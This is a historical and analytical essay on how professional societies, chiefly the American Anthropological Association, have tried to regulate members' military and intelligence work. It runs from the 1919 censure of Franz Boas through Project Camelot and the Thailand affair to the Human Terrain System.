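# How Scientific Societies Have Policed Their Members' Military Research

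## What a professional society can and cannot do to its members

A professional society is a voluntary association of people in one discipline. It runs journals and meetings, and it often has a code of ethics. Since 1919, societies of anthropologists, physicists, mathematicians, psychologists, chemists, microbiologists and computer scientists have argued over what to do about members who work for armed forces and intelligence services. Some condemned such work, some wrote rules for it, and some decided it was none of their business. AI researchers have had the same argument more recently.

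A professional society's power over its members' work depends largely on what they lose by ignoring the society, which is usually not much.

### Why people join, and who has more power over them

The world has perhaps 25,000 scholarly societies, according to an estimate relayed by The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a blog about academic publishing. The American Physical Society's *2025 Annual Report* gives a fair idea of what a large one does. The society (APS) had 50,864 members that year. Its journals published more than 24,000 papers, its meetings drew over 23,000 people, and 30 employers offered about 145 jobs at its four career fairs.

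Researchers join societies for benefits such as journals, training and meetings, but they can do without them. In a survey by the publisher Wiley, 27 per cent of researchers chose access to a peer-reviewed journal as the most appealing benefit of membership and 26 per cent chose training, according to Research Information's *Survey offers insights to aid academic associations*. Grimwade's *Why Do Scientists Join Societies* reports on a smaller poll of 340 magazine readers, about two-thirds of whom named meetings and the company of fellow scientists. Roughly a quarter of Wiley's respondents had belonged to no society in the previous year, and the non-members in Grimwade's poll mostly mentioned cost and irrelevance.

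An employer, by contrast, can dismiss a researcher or move her to another project. Weapons laboratories have this power over their physicists, as AI companies do over their research staff. A funder can reject her next grant application. In American military research the funder is usually the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). A state licensing board can withdraw the legal right to practise. Psychologists need a licence to treat patients, but no licence is required to do physics or train a language model.

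A society's rules can carry more force when a licensing board enforces them. Under *Section 2936* of the California Business and Professions Code, the state's psychology board must apply the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) in its disciplinary cases. Without such a law, a society can enforce its rules only on its own members. The Canadian Psychological Association, for instance, states in its *Rules and Procedures for Dealing with Reports of Unethical Behaviour* that it has no regulatory authority over research, teaching or practice. When the European Association of Social Anthropologists looked at how other associations handle misconduct, it found that those with clear sanctions tend to be in licensed fields (*Codes of Conduct in other scholarly associations*, 2020).

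Societies also need support from the governments whose programmes they might oppose. In 2025, members of the American Physical Society (APS) sent Congress close to 15,000 emails against proposed cuts to science, and APS credits the campaign with helping to restore nearly $10 billion to four federal agencies. APS can still criticise a weapons programme, but its officers have a reason to be selective about which disputes they take up.

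### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The mildest thing a society can do is issue a statement. Its board or council adopts a text calling a programme wrong or unworkable and sends it to the press. A member who ignores the statement faces no formal penalty, though her colleagues may be awkward with her at the next annual meeting.

Many scientific societies have codes of ethics, or written rules of conduct, that are unenforceable because a breach cannot lead to a penalty. For *The Role and Activities of Scientific Societies in Promoting Research Integrity* (2000), staff of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed 126 societies and got 46 usable replies. Thirty-four had some kind of ethics statement. The true share among all societies was probably lower, since the staff had picked societies they thought likely to be active in ethics. The AAAS found that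 many societies used their codes only to educate.

The American Anthropological Association's *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* gives the fullest explanation of why a society would write rules and then decline to enforce them. The association (AAA) had a complaints procedure until May 1995, when its board abolished it on the commission's advice. No case had ever reached the final hearing, and the AAA had never imposed a sanction. It could not afford proper hearings, and it risked being sued if it held improper ones. It gave new members a copy of the rules but did not ask them to agree to them. The commission thought an unworkable procedure made the association look worse than having none.

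Anthropologists who bring a problem to the ethics advisers of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) still get confidential suggestions rather than a verdict, according to its magazine, Anthropology News. In *Ethics, Anthropology, and Adjudication*, Black, writing as chair of the AAA's ethics committee, defended this policy on principle, arguing that a tribunal has to reduce competing moral claims to a single judgment. He also admitted that many of the people who write to the committee want such a judgment.

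A member who ignores a code of this sort loses nothing that the society controls, but the code may still help those who want to follow it. Frankel (1993), in *Professional Societies and Responsible Research Conduct*, pointed out that written standards can help a scientist resist pressure to cut ethical corners, because she can point to a rule instead of a private scruple. That seems right, and it applies best to people who already want to refuse. Frankel found one society that went further. The IEEE, the large society for electrical and electronic engineers, was prepared to file a court brief for a member whose livelihood was at risk because she had followed its code.

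A society can also hold a member ballot, in which the whole membership, rather than just the board or council, votes to take a position or rewrite the code. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists* (2008), AAA members were about to vote on new rules about secrecy in research, largely because of military programmes such as the Human Terrain System, which placed social scientists with American combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. A ballot does not punish anyone either, but after one, opponents can no longer claim that a few officers wrote the policy and the profession disagrees.

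In 2019 the US National Academy of Sciences, an honorific body that elects its members, asked them whether it should be able to expel people. The University of Michigan's *National Academy of Sciences to allow expulsion of harassers* reports that 84 per cent of the votes were in favour. The academy did not disclose how many of the 2,242 eligible voters took part, so the share of them who supported the change is unknown.

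Refusing services is the first measure with a material effect. A society can turn away a military employer's job advertisements, close its journals to certain papers or deny a sponsor meeting space. Much of the burden falls on the sponsor, who has to recruit somewhere else, but individuals can be affected too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can bar someone who breaks its code from some or all of its publications, and the American Society for Microbiology told the AAAS conference in 2000 that it could shut a plagiarist out of its journals for up to five years. Such a ban is severe for a young academic who needs papers to get a post, but it may hardly matter to a weapons designer whose results are secret anyway.

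Censure is a society's formal condemnation of a member, short of expulsion. Under the American Physical Society's *APS Ethics Investigation and Resolution Procedures*, in force since January 2025, the chair of the ethics committee censures a member by letter for a violation that has done substantial harm to another person or to the profession. A reprimand is a milder letter for violations unlikely to do such harm. Censure punishes a member by damaging her reputation, so a censure that nobody else hears about is close to a private rebuke. APS keeps its proceedings confidential. The societies that Frankel studied varied widely in how they notified others, and only a few publicised their decisions.

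The last step is expulsion. An expelled member loses her vote, her right to hold office and her discounts, but keeps her job, her grants, her degree and any licence she has. Societies also make expulsion difficult. An ACM member who contests a penalty can insist on a hearing before the ACM Council, and then at least three-quarters of all Council members must vote against her. The National Academy of Sciences first expelled a scientist in 2021, 158 years after its founding, and BuzzFeed News reported that the case concerned sexual harassment.

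This order ranks the sanctions by formality, which is not a very good guide to how much they hurt a member. Most academics would probably prefer expulsion from a society to a five-year ban from the journals in their field.

### Whose conduct a society will judge

The penalties matter only if the society agrees to hear the case, and for military work it often won't. APS distinguishes its own activities, such as meetings and journals, from everything else, including members' work for other employers. It does not investigate outside conduct itself. Anyone who complains about such conduct must supply either an admission by the accused or a finding or record of action from a credible body, such as a court, a government agency or the employer.

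A government laboratory is very unlikely to find a physicist guilty of misconduct for designing the warheads it hired her to design. Designing warheads also doesn't resemble any of the American Physical Society's (APS) examples of unethical conduct, which range from harassment and scientific misconduct to "dishonor to the Society". The list is not exhaustive, so a determined committee might still decide that weapons work counts. But the caseload suggests that the system exists for other purposes. The APS *2025 Ethics Report* has 33 complaints and 26 dismissals, sorted into harassment, discrimination, research integrity and "other".

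ACM's officers may decline a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest in it. The APA went furthest, announcing in 2018 that it would accept complaints against members only where no other forum existed. Pope (2018) pointed out in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* that an inspector general or the military chain of command could now settle complaints about psychologists at places like the Guantánamo Bay detention camp. The APA's stated reason was that it lacks governments' powers of investigation. This is true of every society, but the policy leaves the judgment of these psychologists' work to the institution that ordered it.

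Researchers who find their society too slow or too timid can organise a non-participation pledge, a public promise by individuals not to take part in, or take money for, a named kind of work. Organisers don't need a board's consent and can sign up people who belong to no society. A signatory who breaks the pledge risks only embarrassment. A bigger problem is that the number of signatures is hard to interpret, because the people quickest to sign are often those who would never have done the work. A long list of names may therefore deprive the sponsor of very few researchers.

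### Four kinds of military work

"Military research" covers jobs that have little in common, and a society's reach differs a great deal between them.

Weapons designers mostly work for government laboratories or contractors, often in secret. Their employer provides their salary, colleagues and standing, so they can get by without a professional society.

Basic research on military money happens largely in universities. The Pentagon pays a mathematician or physicist to work on a general problem, and she publishes the results like anyone else. She depends on journals and her peers' good opinion, so a society has some influence over her. But researchers are replaceable, meaning that a military sponsor or employer can find someone else when one refuses. If forty people apply for ten grants and five of them withdraw on principle, the sponsor still funds ten projects.

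Consultants and members of expert panels advise the government part-time, and this is the easiest kind of military work to keep secret. The government wants particular people for it, sometimes very eminent ones, which makes them harder to replace.

When an anthropologist interviews villagers for an army or a psychologist assists at an interrogation, a society can object without taking any view of the war, because its ordinary rules for work on people already apply. The AAA's commission listed a researcher's duties to the people she studies, including to do no harm, to disclose the purpose of the work fully and to obtain informed consent. It also recommended that these duties stay the same whoever funds the work. Such duties don't apply to a bomb designer, who has no research subjects.

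### Telling whether it worked

Societies have seldom checked whether their rules change anything. In the AAAS survey, three societies said that they ran surveys to find out and two mentioned informal feedback, and the conference report called the societies' views on what works "seat-of-the-pants judgments". Whether enforcement deters anyone was, in its words, "by no means settled". For military work the evidence has to come from the history of particular cases, and four questions apply to each of them:

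- Did members refuse the work, or leave it?
- Did the sponsor change what it did?
- Did the change last?
- What else could explain the outcome?

The last question is the one that people skip. An invented example shows why it matters.

Suppose an army pays forty hydrologists to map wells in a province where it is fighting. Their professional society condemns the programme in March, and the army shuts it down nineteen months later. Ten hydrologists a year left before the condemnation and eleven a year left after it, and the army took six weeks to fill a post in both periods. Meanwhile, the government brought half its troops home. A sister programme of forty road engineers closed on the same day as the hydrologists' programme, though the engineers' society had never commented on it. The troop withdrawal explains both closures, although newspapers credit the hydrologists' society. The condemnation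 explains at most one extra resignation a year.

If twenty-five hydrologists had instead left in the year after the vote, posts had stood empty for six months, and the road engineers had carried on as before, the society's claim would look much stronger. It would look nearly as strong if the army had kept the programme open with half its desks empty, because a programme can survive a condemnation that hurt it and can also close for other reasons.

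Even the second version leaves the cause uncertain. If a roadside bomb killed two of the hydrologists that April, potential recruits had another reason to stay away, and nobody could tell from the dates alone which reason kept them away. An investigator would have to ask the people who turned the job down.

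## Anthropologists and covert work, 1919 to 1971

On 20 December 1919 the magazine The Nation printed a letter by Franz Boas under the heading "Scientists as Spies". Boas, the Columbia University professor who had built up academic anthropology in the United States, accused four unnamed anthropologists of spying in Central America during the First World War while pretending to do research. Ten days later the American Anthropological Association (AAA) censured Boas, one of its founders and a former president, but took no action against the spies.

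### The censure of Franz Boas

Boas was prepared to excuse a businessman who spied for his country, but not a scientist, according to the extract in Times of San Diego's *Franz Boas* (2018). He also predicted that spying by scientists would lead foreign governments to suspect every visiting researcher, including the honest ones.

He seems to have had his facts right. The anthropologist David Price later obtained the FBI's file on one of the four, the Harvard archaeologist Samuel Lothrop. Price reported in The Nation's *Anthropologists as Spies* that Lothrop had worked for naval intelligence in the Caribbean until his identity became known. The other three were Sylvanus Morley, Herbert Spinden and John Mason.

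The AAA's council met at Harvard on 30 December and passed a motion calling Boas's charge "unjustified" and disowning it. Historians usually give the count as 20 to 10. Lothrop, Morley and Spinden voted for it. Mason did not, and later wrote to Boas to apologise, explaining that he had spied out of patriotic duty. The council worried less about the truth of the charge than that the publicity would make fieldwork harder for everyone else.

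Historians have found several other motives. George Stocking, whose 1968 account is the standard one, showed that the votes against Boas came mostly from anthropologists with ties to Harvard and Washington, the rivals of Boas's camp at Columbia. Marshall Hyatt suggested that antisemitism played a part. Boas had also made himself unpopular during the war. When Columbia asked in 1917 how his department could help, he replied that its most important duty was to work for peace (*Franz Boas*, University of Nebraska Press, 2022).

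The best eyewitness account is a 1951 letter by Leslie Spier, published in full in *The Shameful Business* (Price 2001). Spier blamed Charles Walcott, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who hated Boas and found a willing colleague to move the resolution. Spier was close to Boas's circle and was writing 32 years after the event, so his view of Walcott needs some caution. He also thought some voters, perhaps many, were just being conventionally patriotic. None of these motives amounts to a considered opinion that researchers may spy, so the vote is poor evidence that anthropologists in 1919 held one.

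Boas lost his seat on the AAA's council, though Spier believed that Boas's term had run out and nobody re-elected him. He also had to leave the National Research Council, and Walcott dismissed him from an honorary post at the Smithsonian, which forced him to find other money for his handbook of American Indian languages. Within a few years he was back on the AAA's council.

Lothrop returned to spying and arrived in Lima for the FBI in December 1940, posing as an archaeologist on a dig. By the following August he was complaining that his cover was "wearing thin", since somebody would eventually ask why an archaeologist spent most of his time in towns. Price argues that the AAA's 1919 censure had taught Lothrop and others that they could spy under cover of science. Price may be right, but about half of America's anthropologists contributed to the Second World War in some way, and Lothrop might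 well have volunteered regardless.

The AAA's members voted to rescind the censure in June 2005, more than sixty years after Boas's death. The resolution, *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (American Anthropological Association, 2005), "entirely repudiates the 1919 motion" but sets no rule for current members.

### Project Camelot and the first rules

For decades after the censure, the AAA had no rule against covert work. In the early 1950s, its board secretly agreed to let the CIA compile a directory of members' languages and regions and keep a copy.

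The association's attitude changed after Project Camelot, in which American University in Washington managed an army-funded study of the causes of internal wars. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung exposed it in 1965. Protests followed, especially in Chile, and the Pentagon cancelled the project. Researchers unconnected with Camelot also had to suspend their work in Chile.

Hill, a former member of the AAA's ethics committee, writes in the history *The Committee on Ethics* that several later writers denied that Camelot involved any secret research. But many anthropologists believed that it had, and they concluded that other countries might shut them out and that governments might use their findings to control or even kill the people they studied. The AAA's resolutions did not cause the cancellation, because they came after the project had collapsed.

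The association asked Ralph Beals, a former president, to investigate. One of his correspondents, Elizabeth Bacon, told him that the CIA was funding fieldwork through private foundations and listed six that she suspected. Price (2016) found in *Cold War Anthropology* that later disclosures confirmed three of the six as CIA fronts. Beals left all the names out of his report.

His work led to the *Statement on Problems of Anthropological Research and Ethics*, which passed by 727 votes to 59 and became AAA policy in March 1967. The statement declares that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science" and tells academics to avoid clandestine intelligence work. It was otherwise mild. Its limits on university contracts would lapse if Congress declared war, and it called for more social science advice to the White House. Price points out that the word "harm" never appears in it.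 The drafters were more worried about anthropology's reputation than about harm.

In August 1968 the AAA's journal carried a full-page navy advertisement for an anthropologist to work in Saigon. The job was to study enemy propaganda and identify the "vulnerabilities" of its audiences, and it paid $14,409 a year plus 25 percent for the foreign posting. Members complained, and the editor answered that he had no policy that let him refuse the advertisement. Early in 1969 a new, temporary ethics committee established a policy that the AAA would no longer advertise jobs whose results the wider scholarly community could not see.

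The same committee drafted a code of ethics over a weekend in January 1969. Some members compared it to Nazi Germany and *Animal Farm*.

### The Thailand papers

Thailand's government was fighting a communist insurgency with American help, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) wanted social scientists to study the villages. In October 1966 Charles Keyes, an anthropologist at the University of Washington, wrote to ARPA on behalf of seven scholars, warning that colleagues thought the work could become a second Project Camelot. Seymour Deitchman, the official in charge, reassured them and then asked for their help. Keyes decided he could do more good by steering the programme than by exposing it.

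On 30 March 1970 an anti-war group, the Student Mobilization Committee, gave a bundle of papers to Eric Wolf, the chairman of the AAA's ethics committee, and Joseph Jorgensen, another member. A research assistant had copied the papers without permission from the files of Michael Moerman, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of Keyes's seven.

Wolf and Jorgensen described the papers that November in *Anthropology on the Warpath in Thailand*. The papers, which were private but not classified, included the minutes of an academic council that advised the American aid mission, which devoted about three-quarters of its effort in Thailand to counterinsurgency. They also included a proposal, for which ARPA paid more than a million dollars, to measure which programmes kept villagers from supporting the insurgents. According to the proposal, if offering food in return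 for services had little effect, "burning the crops" would probably make the offer more effective.

Wolf and Jorgensen wrote privately to the four anthropologists who appeared most often in the documents, and issued a statement saying that the documents contradicted the AAA's resolutions on secret research. The students published the names. In May the AAA's board unanimously reprimanded Wolf and Jorgensen for exceeding their committee's remit, and both resigned from the committee.

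George Foster, the AAA's president, defended the reprimand in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the committee's only task was to propose its own functions, and that its chairman had condemned colleagues on stolen evidence the day he received it. Foster was right that the accused had to answer before most of them knew what the documents contained. But two members of his board said publicly that the board hadn't studied the documents closely enough to judge whether they were significant.

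The accused anthropologists said that none of their research was secret and that they had been trying to educate officials so that the programmes would help rather than hurt villagers. This is a serious defence if the officials were going to act anyway. Wolf and Jorgensen replied that a consultant can't control what a government does with his advice. Their example was a "village data card" from a research centre in northern Thailand, which had spaces for map coordinates, the headman's name and the weapons on hand. A police force could use such a card whatever the researcher intended.

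Wolf and Jorgensen's case had weak points. Peter Hinton, who had advised a neighbouring centre that they also implicated, wrote that the centre had turned ARPA away and that most of the visiting foreign scholars had boycotted an ARPA-financed meeting. Delmos Jones, the researcher they had praised anonymously as a lone dissenter, told The New York Review of Books that he was not the person they had described. The Dutch anthropologist A. J. F. Köbben shared their politics but doubted that a code of ethics could settle the matter. He had lived under German occupation and was grateful to the American anthropologists who had helped to defeat the Nazis. He thought that objecting to counterinsurgency in Thailand meant objecting to that particular war.

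In November 1970 the board appointed a committee to investigate, led by Margaret Mead, the best-known anthropologist in the country. After going through 6,000 pages of documents, the committee concluded that American intelligence units had "very likely" instigated secret work among Thai people, though it had no conclusive evidence. It also found that no civilian member of the AAA had broken the 1967 statement, and that some members of the ethics committee had behaved unethically by making unproved accusations. At the annual meeting in New York in November 1971, the association's members overwhelmingly rejected the report as a whitewash.

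Their vote did not convict anyone, and the AAA never punished the Thailand specialists. As in 1919, its only formal reprimand went to the accusers.

### The 1971 Principles and their revisions

The AAA's council adopted a code, the *Principles of Professional Responsibility*, in May 1971, six months before the members rejected Mead's report. The first draft predated the leak by more than a year. Camelot, Vietnam and the navy's advertisement had already made some kind of code likely, and the Thailand affair added urgency. After the board forbade the ethics committee to investigate cases, writing rules was most of the committee's remaining work.

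The American Anthropological Association's *Principles of Professional Responsibility* (1971) was much stricter than the 1967 rules. An anthropologist's "paramount responsibility" was to the people she studied, and their interests came first in any conflict. She could not give a sponsor any report that was unavailable to the public. In dealings with governments, she was to agree to "no secret research, no secret reports or debriefings of any kind". The code also dropped the 1967 exception for declared wars. Members who followed these rules would have had to refuse most intelligence work. But the epilogue described the code as guidance, not a means of punishment.

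By 1990 the ban on secrecy was gone. Anthropologists were now merely "under no professional obligation" to report to government officials, unless they had agreed to in their terms of employment. Price, writing in The Nation, attributed the change largely to a revision in 1984. But the American Anthropological Association's own copy, as amended through November 1986, still contains the ban, so it probably lasted a few years longer than he thought.

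The commission that ended the AAA's complaints procedure in 1995 also dropped any expectation that researchers promote the welfare of the people they study, reasoning that communities disagree about what is good for them and that some groups, such as terrorists and drug cartels, don't deserve the help. It kept the requirement that researchers disclose the purpose of their work, which a spy posing as an archaeologist would violate. Members of the ethics committee therefore argued in 2000 that the code still implicitly forbade spying. The committee's chairman, Joe Watkins, told Price that the AAA would not investigate a spy even if it caught one.

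The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan reopened the question. The American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007), by a commission on military and intelligence work, did not rule out such work but recommended clearer rules on harm, consent and openness. Later in the month of its release, members at the annual meeting went further, voting to demand the return of the 1971 language on secret research, according to a news story in Middle East Forum's *Secrecy and Anthropology*. The vote did not change the code; the resolution's sponsors had missed the deadline for sending it automatically to the whole membership.

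### Whether anthropologists stopped

There is no good count of the anthropologists who left government work because of the 1971 code, and the clearest evidence of refusal predates it.

The leaked papers included the minutes of a conference in the summer of 1967, at which officials and academics discussed recruiting social scientists to work on military problems. The participants complained repeatedly that most social scientists did not want to work for the government. They blamed professional ethics, the Vietnam War, memories of Camelot and universities' dislike of classified research. They considered offering higher salaries and more interesting problems, and hiring a few eminent people at great expense as an example to the rest. The AAA had adopted its first statement a few months before the conference, and it adopted the stricter code four years later.

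Despite this reluctance, ARPA still had enough contractors. In November 1969 it had nineteen Thailand projects of its own and sixteen outside contracts, which involved eleven universities and private institutes. Not all of these employed anthropologists, but ARPA could evidently find researchers willing to do counterinsurgency work two years after the AAA had told its members to stay out of clandestine activities.

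There is less evidence for the years after 1971. Hill writes that the dispute over secret research had faded by 1972, essentially because the war was ending. The ethics committee then received three to six cases a year, mostly about plagiarism and other quarrels between colleagues. The lack of complaints about secret work doesn't show that it had stopped, since outsiders rarely learn of such work and the committee could do little about it anyway. The end of the war also reduced the government's demand for research on insurgents at about the time the code was adopted, so the dates alone can't establish whether any decline in secret work was due to the code or to the lower demand.

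The unpopularity of the Vietnam War probably explains more of the refusals than the code does, though the code may have helped some people to refuse, in the way Frankel described. Other wars offer limited support for this view. The American Anthropological Association coordinated its members' contributions to the Second World War, and few objected when some members proposed helping the allied side in the Gulf War of 1991. The association's 2007 commission also observed that attitudes to military work had depended partly on the character of the war. The comparison with the Gulf War is imperfect, because the ban on secrecy had ended by then.

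The job market worked against the 1971 rules. Competition for posts and contract funds grew after the war, and more anthropologists went to work for agencies and companies that owned their data and could keep it confidential. The rules threatened ordinary jobs like these as well as spying. Price lists these anthropologists' discomfort among the reasons for the AAA's retreat. The job market probably changed the code more than the code changed where anthropologists worked. The AAA still had no express ban on secret research in 2006, when the army launched the Human Terrain System.

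## The anthropologists' condemnation of the Human Terrain System

The first Human Terrain Team joined an American brigade in the Afghan province of Khost on 7 February 2007. Its five members, some soldiers and some civilians, were there to explain the local population to the brigade's commander. The board of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) condemned the programme that October, when the Army had six teams in the field, but the Army went on to field 31.

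### What the teams did

The Human Terrain System (HTS) started as a trial that was supposed to run for two years. The Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs paid $20.4 million for five teams, according to Sims's *The Human Terrain System*, a history that the US Army War College published in 2015. Soon after the first team arrived, commanders in Iraq sent an urgent request for many more. "We were building this plane in flight," Steve Fondacaro, the programme's manager, told Sims.

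Within a year the Army wanted 26 teams, at a cost of more than $100 million annually, according to *Turnaround* (2015) by Green, a former HTS personnel manager. The program peaked at 31 teams, according to the historian Brian Price's *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (2017). Estimates of its total cost range from $726 million in CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015) to almost $800 million in Green's account.

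Each team had five to nine people and was usually led by a serving or retired officer. One or two academic social scientists supplied the expertise, a few analysts gathered information in the field, and one or two managers handled the data and its classification. Some of the civilians carried weapons. The team reported directly to the staff of a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers, so in principle its findings could affect anything the brigade did.

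Fondacaro told ASIS International's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) that before an Iraqi provincial election, a team had traced a run of bomb attacks to resentment among Sunnis in the north of its area that most of the polling stations were in the Shia south. He said the provincial government paid for free buses at the team's suggestion, and the vote passed without violence. Michael Davies, who helped write a National Defense University study of HTS, wrote in E-International Relations that a team member discovered the Army's purchases for a base were pushing up local prices so much that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them.

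These success stories come from people who thought well of the programme. Much of the work was more modest. Teams compiled profiles of one village after another, which one commander compared to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun.

### The board's statement of October 2007

The American Anthropological Association (AAA) already had a commission studying military and intelligence work when newspapers began reporting on the Human Terrain System (HTS), but the commission hadn't examined the programme closely. In a memo of 10 October 2007, which the AAA later printed with the commission's report, the commission advised the board not to let journalists or angry members pressure it into acting before it knew the facts. Nine days later, the commission expected the members to act soon regardless, and it sent the board draft wording for a narrow statement about HTS.

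The board used much of the draft in its statement, which the American Anthropological Association (2007) published on 31 October. The statement gave five grounds for disapproving of HTS.

The first objection was that a contractor travelling with soldiers in a war zone could not always make clear that she was an anthropologist. The AAA's code required anthropologists to disclose who they were and what they were doing.

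The board's second objection was that HTS anthropologists had conflicting duties. They had obligations to the unit that employed them and to the people they interviewed, whom the code forbade them to harm, and those two groups might be fighting each other. Fieldworkers had unexpectedly found themselves in such situations before and had to get out of them, but the commission pointed out that anyone who joined a Human Terrain Team knew about the conflict in advance.

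Third, the code required voluntary informed consent. A villager who sees an armed patrol arrive with a researcher may not feel free to send the researcher away. This is probably the strongest of the five grounds, because it applies even to a scrupulous anthropologist working for a well-meaning commander. Fondacaro answered that HTS followed the Pentagon's own rules on research with human subjects, but following those rules doesn't show that villagers felt able to refuse.

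The board's fourth ground was that the work could harm the people studied, because commanders might use a team's information to choose targets, immediately or years later. The board presented this as a risk and did not claim that it had happened.

The last was danger to other anthropologists. If people abroad associated anthropology with American military operations, they might turn on researchers who had nothing to do with HTS and on the people who talked to those researchers. Boas had made a similar prediction in 1919.

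The board changed its commission's draft in three ways. It removed the objection that HTS anthropologists could not publish their results because troop movements were often secret. The draft had also called it "impossible" to do fieldwork in HTS consistently with the code, but the board said only that violations were likely. Finally, the board added a passage describing HTS as part of a war in Iraq that was "widely recognized as a denial of human rights" and based on faulty intelligence.

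The passage on the war was a mistake, at least tactically. The five grounds for condemning the programme would apply equally in a war that anthropologists supported. The commission's draft had not mentioned the merits of the war, and its final report warned against basing ethical judgments on whether anthropologists approved of the government's policies. By condemning the war as well as the programme, the board made it easy to dismiss its objections to the programme as a result of its opposition to the war.

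### Two reports, a pledge and a new rule

The commission's report, the American Anthropological Association's *CEAUSSIC Report to AAA Executive Board* (2007), reached the board on 28 November, four weeks after the board's statement. It neither endorsed nor opposed work for the military and intelligence agencies. The commission's membership helps explain this. It included David Price, the historian of anthropologists' covert work and a prominent critic of HTS, but also an employee of Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work, and an employee of the Marine Corps' intelligence service.

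The commission's members agreed that the jobs differed too much for a single verdict. They thought it could be acceptable to teach soldiers about a culture, study the military as an organisation, or examine the bodies of possible victims of a military attack. But they thought a job with HTS was unlikely to meet the code's requirements, and that an anthropologist should decline it if it didn't. The commission was much more lenient about job advertisements than the AAA had been in 1969. It wanted a panel to vet them, but the AAA's newspaper would still print the employer's contact details even when the panel rejected an advertisement.

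The commission spent about a year studying only HTS for its second report, published in December 2009, and interviewed dozens of people, mainly current and former members of the programme. It concluded that HTS combined research, intelligence gathering and counterinsurgency, and that these aims were irreconcilable. The programme was part of a Pentagon intelligence unit, and its data would probably end up in military intelligence even if nobody intended it. In a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, the commission wrote that work done under these conditions could not be "a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

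The commission also told the AAA to "emphasize the incompatibility of HTS with disciplinary ethics" to job seekers, according to the website of Human Terrain, a documentary about the programme. This verdict was stronger than the one in 2007 and rested on better evidence, but it concerned only one programme. Robert Albro, who chaired the commission by then, objected to social scientists asking questions in a combat zone while carrying a gun, but he still had no objection in principle to their working with the military.

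In the summer of 2007, before the board had said anything, eleven anthropologists founded the Network of Concerned Anthropologists and asked colleagues to pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency work or direct support for combat. The pledge covered far more than HTS. It probably lost the Army few recruits at first, since the founders, who included David Price, Roberto González and Hugh Gusterson, were unlikely to join a Human Terrain Team anyway.

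The AAA had no way to act on any call to expel members who joined HTS, since it had given up its complaints procedure in 1995. The commission called it "unacceptable to demonize" colleagues who had chosen careers in national security. Anthropologists who disliked the AAA's verdict could also turn to the Society for Applied Anthropology, a separate body, which had decided that HTS did not directly affect anything in its own code.

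The AAA eventually changed its rules on secrecy, which the members' vote of November 2007 had failed to do. A reading list in the Online Ethics Center's *Social Scientists and the Human Terrain System (HTS) Project* cites a February 2009 report in The Chronicle of Higher Education that anthropologists had adopted new language against secret research. HTS was still expanding at the time.

### The defenders' case

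The best argument for HTS was that soldiers would be in the villages anyway, and better-informed soldiers might kill fewer people. Adam Silverman, a social scientist who served in Iraq, wrote in 2009 that his job was to tell commanders what the population wanted and to promote options that did not involve killing. He and his teammates also mapped archaeological sites so the Army would not build on them.

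Nobody knows how many lives the Human Terrain System saved. An Army colonel told Congress that one team had cut his brigade's violent clashes in Afghanistan by 60 to 70 per cent. But without a comparable brigade that had no team, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the team caused. Critics who asked the Pentagon for data behind such claims had received none by early 2008.

The better evidence comes from four sets of interviews with commanders, conducted by West Point, the Center for Naval Analyses, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the National Defense University. In each, most commanders valued their teams, which is fairly good evidence that the teams were useful to the Army. It doesn't settle the AAA's complaint, which concerned the Iraqis and Afghans whom the teams interviewed. A commander could value the research even if those people had not freely agreed to it.

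Davies acknowledges that some commanders demanded help with choosing targets, but says that the teams refused and that only a tiny minority of commanders valued cultural knowledge solely for targeting. One HTS anthropologist told a Dallas newspaper that she wasn't worried about her information being used to kill or capture insurgents, since people were going to look for them anyway. David Price told Time that the Army appeared to be using the teams' work to find targets. Ben Wintersteen, who had a master's degree in anthropology and had just finished HTS training, thought that nobody could tell when a team broke ethical guidelines in the field. If he was right, nobody could check the critics' suspicions or the defenders' assurances.

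The defenders also complained that the board had condemned teams it hadn't studied, as the board had admitted in its statement. This complaint is stronger against the fourth ground, which depended on what commanders did with the information, than against the third. It became much weaker after the interviews for the 2009 report, although Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, still accused senior AAA members of doing research on HTS that failed basic academic standards.

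The commission's original objection to secrecy, which the board had dropped, turned out to be well founded. The founders of HTS had wanted to keep the teams' work unclassified so that universities could use it. Brian Price, who would have liked that too, reports that the Army restricted almost all of it to official use and classified much of it as secret. A new director, who came from Army intelligence in 2010, tightened the restrictions further. Price thinks this made collaboration with academics virtually impossible.

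### Who took the jobs

HTS employed few anthropologists. According to Davies, the Center for Naval Analyses sorted the staff by academic discipline in 2010 and found that few had degrees in anthropology or in the study of the regions where they worked, though Davies gives no exact number. Wintersteen's training class had about 50 people, of whom about 13 were social scientists and five had doctorates. Many of the others came from the military.

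Wintersteen, a Human Terrain System trainee, complained to Time that the AAA was discouraging "highly motivated, ethical, critical anthropologists" from joining, and said that both soldiers and locals would suffer for it. His is the clearest testimony that the condemnation kept people away, but he was only one trainee, and he was speaking about people who had not applied.

The people who ran the recruitment mostly blamed other things. Fondacaro said it was hard to find social scientists who had done fieldwork in Iraq or Afghanistan because both countries had long been closed to researchers. David Zacharias managed the programme for BAE Systems, the contractor that did the hiring. He told Sims that anthropologists were harder to find than other social scientists, "so it turned into a social science hunt", but didn't say why. Sims puts most of the blame on BAE, which accepted about 80 per cent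 of the people it interviewed and earned no bonus for finding good ones. Outside reviewers in 2009 thought it likely that applicants were dropping out because they were frustrated with a contractor.

Professional disapproval probably did keep some anthropologists out of HTS, since none of these accounts fully explains why so few joined. The closed borders explain why HTS found few experts on Afghanistan, but anthropologists who had worked elsewhere, such as in Peru, could have applied, and hardly any did. Careless hiring explains why HTS employed unsuitable people, but not why so few of them were anthropologists. Fondacaro also had an obvious reason not to admit that his critics were hurting him.

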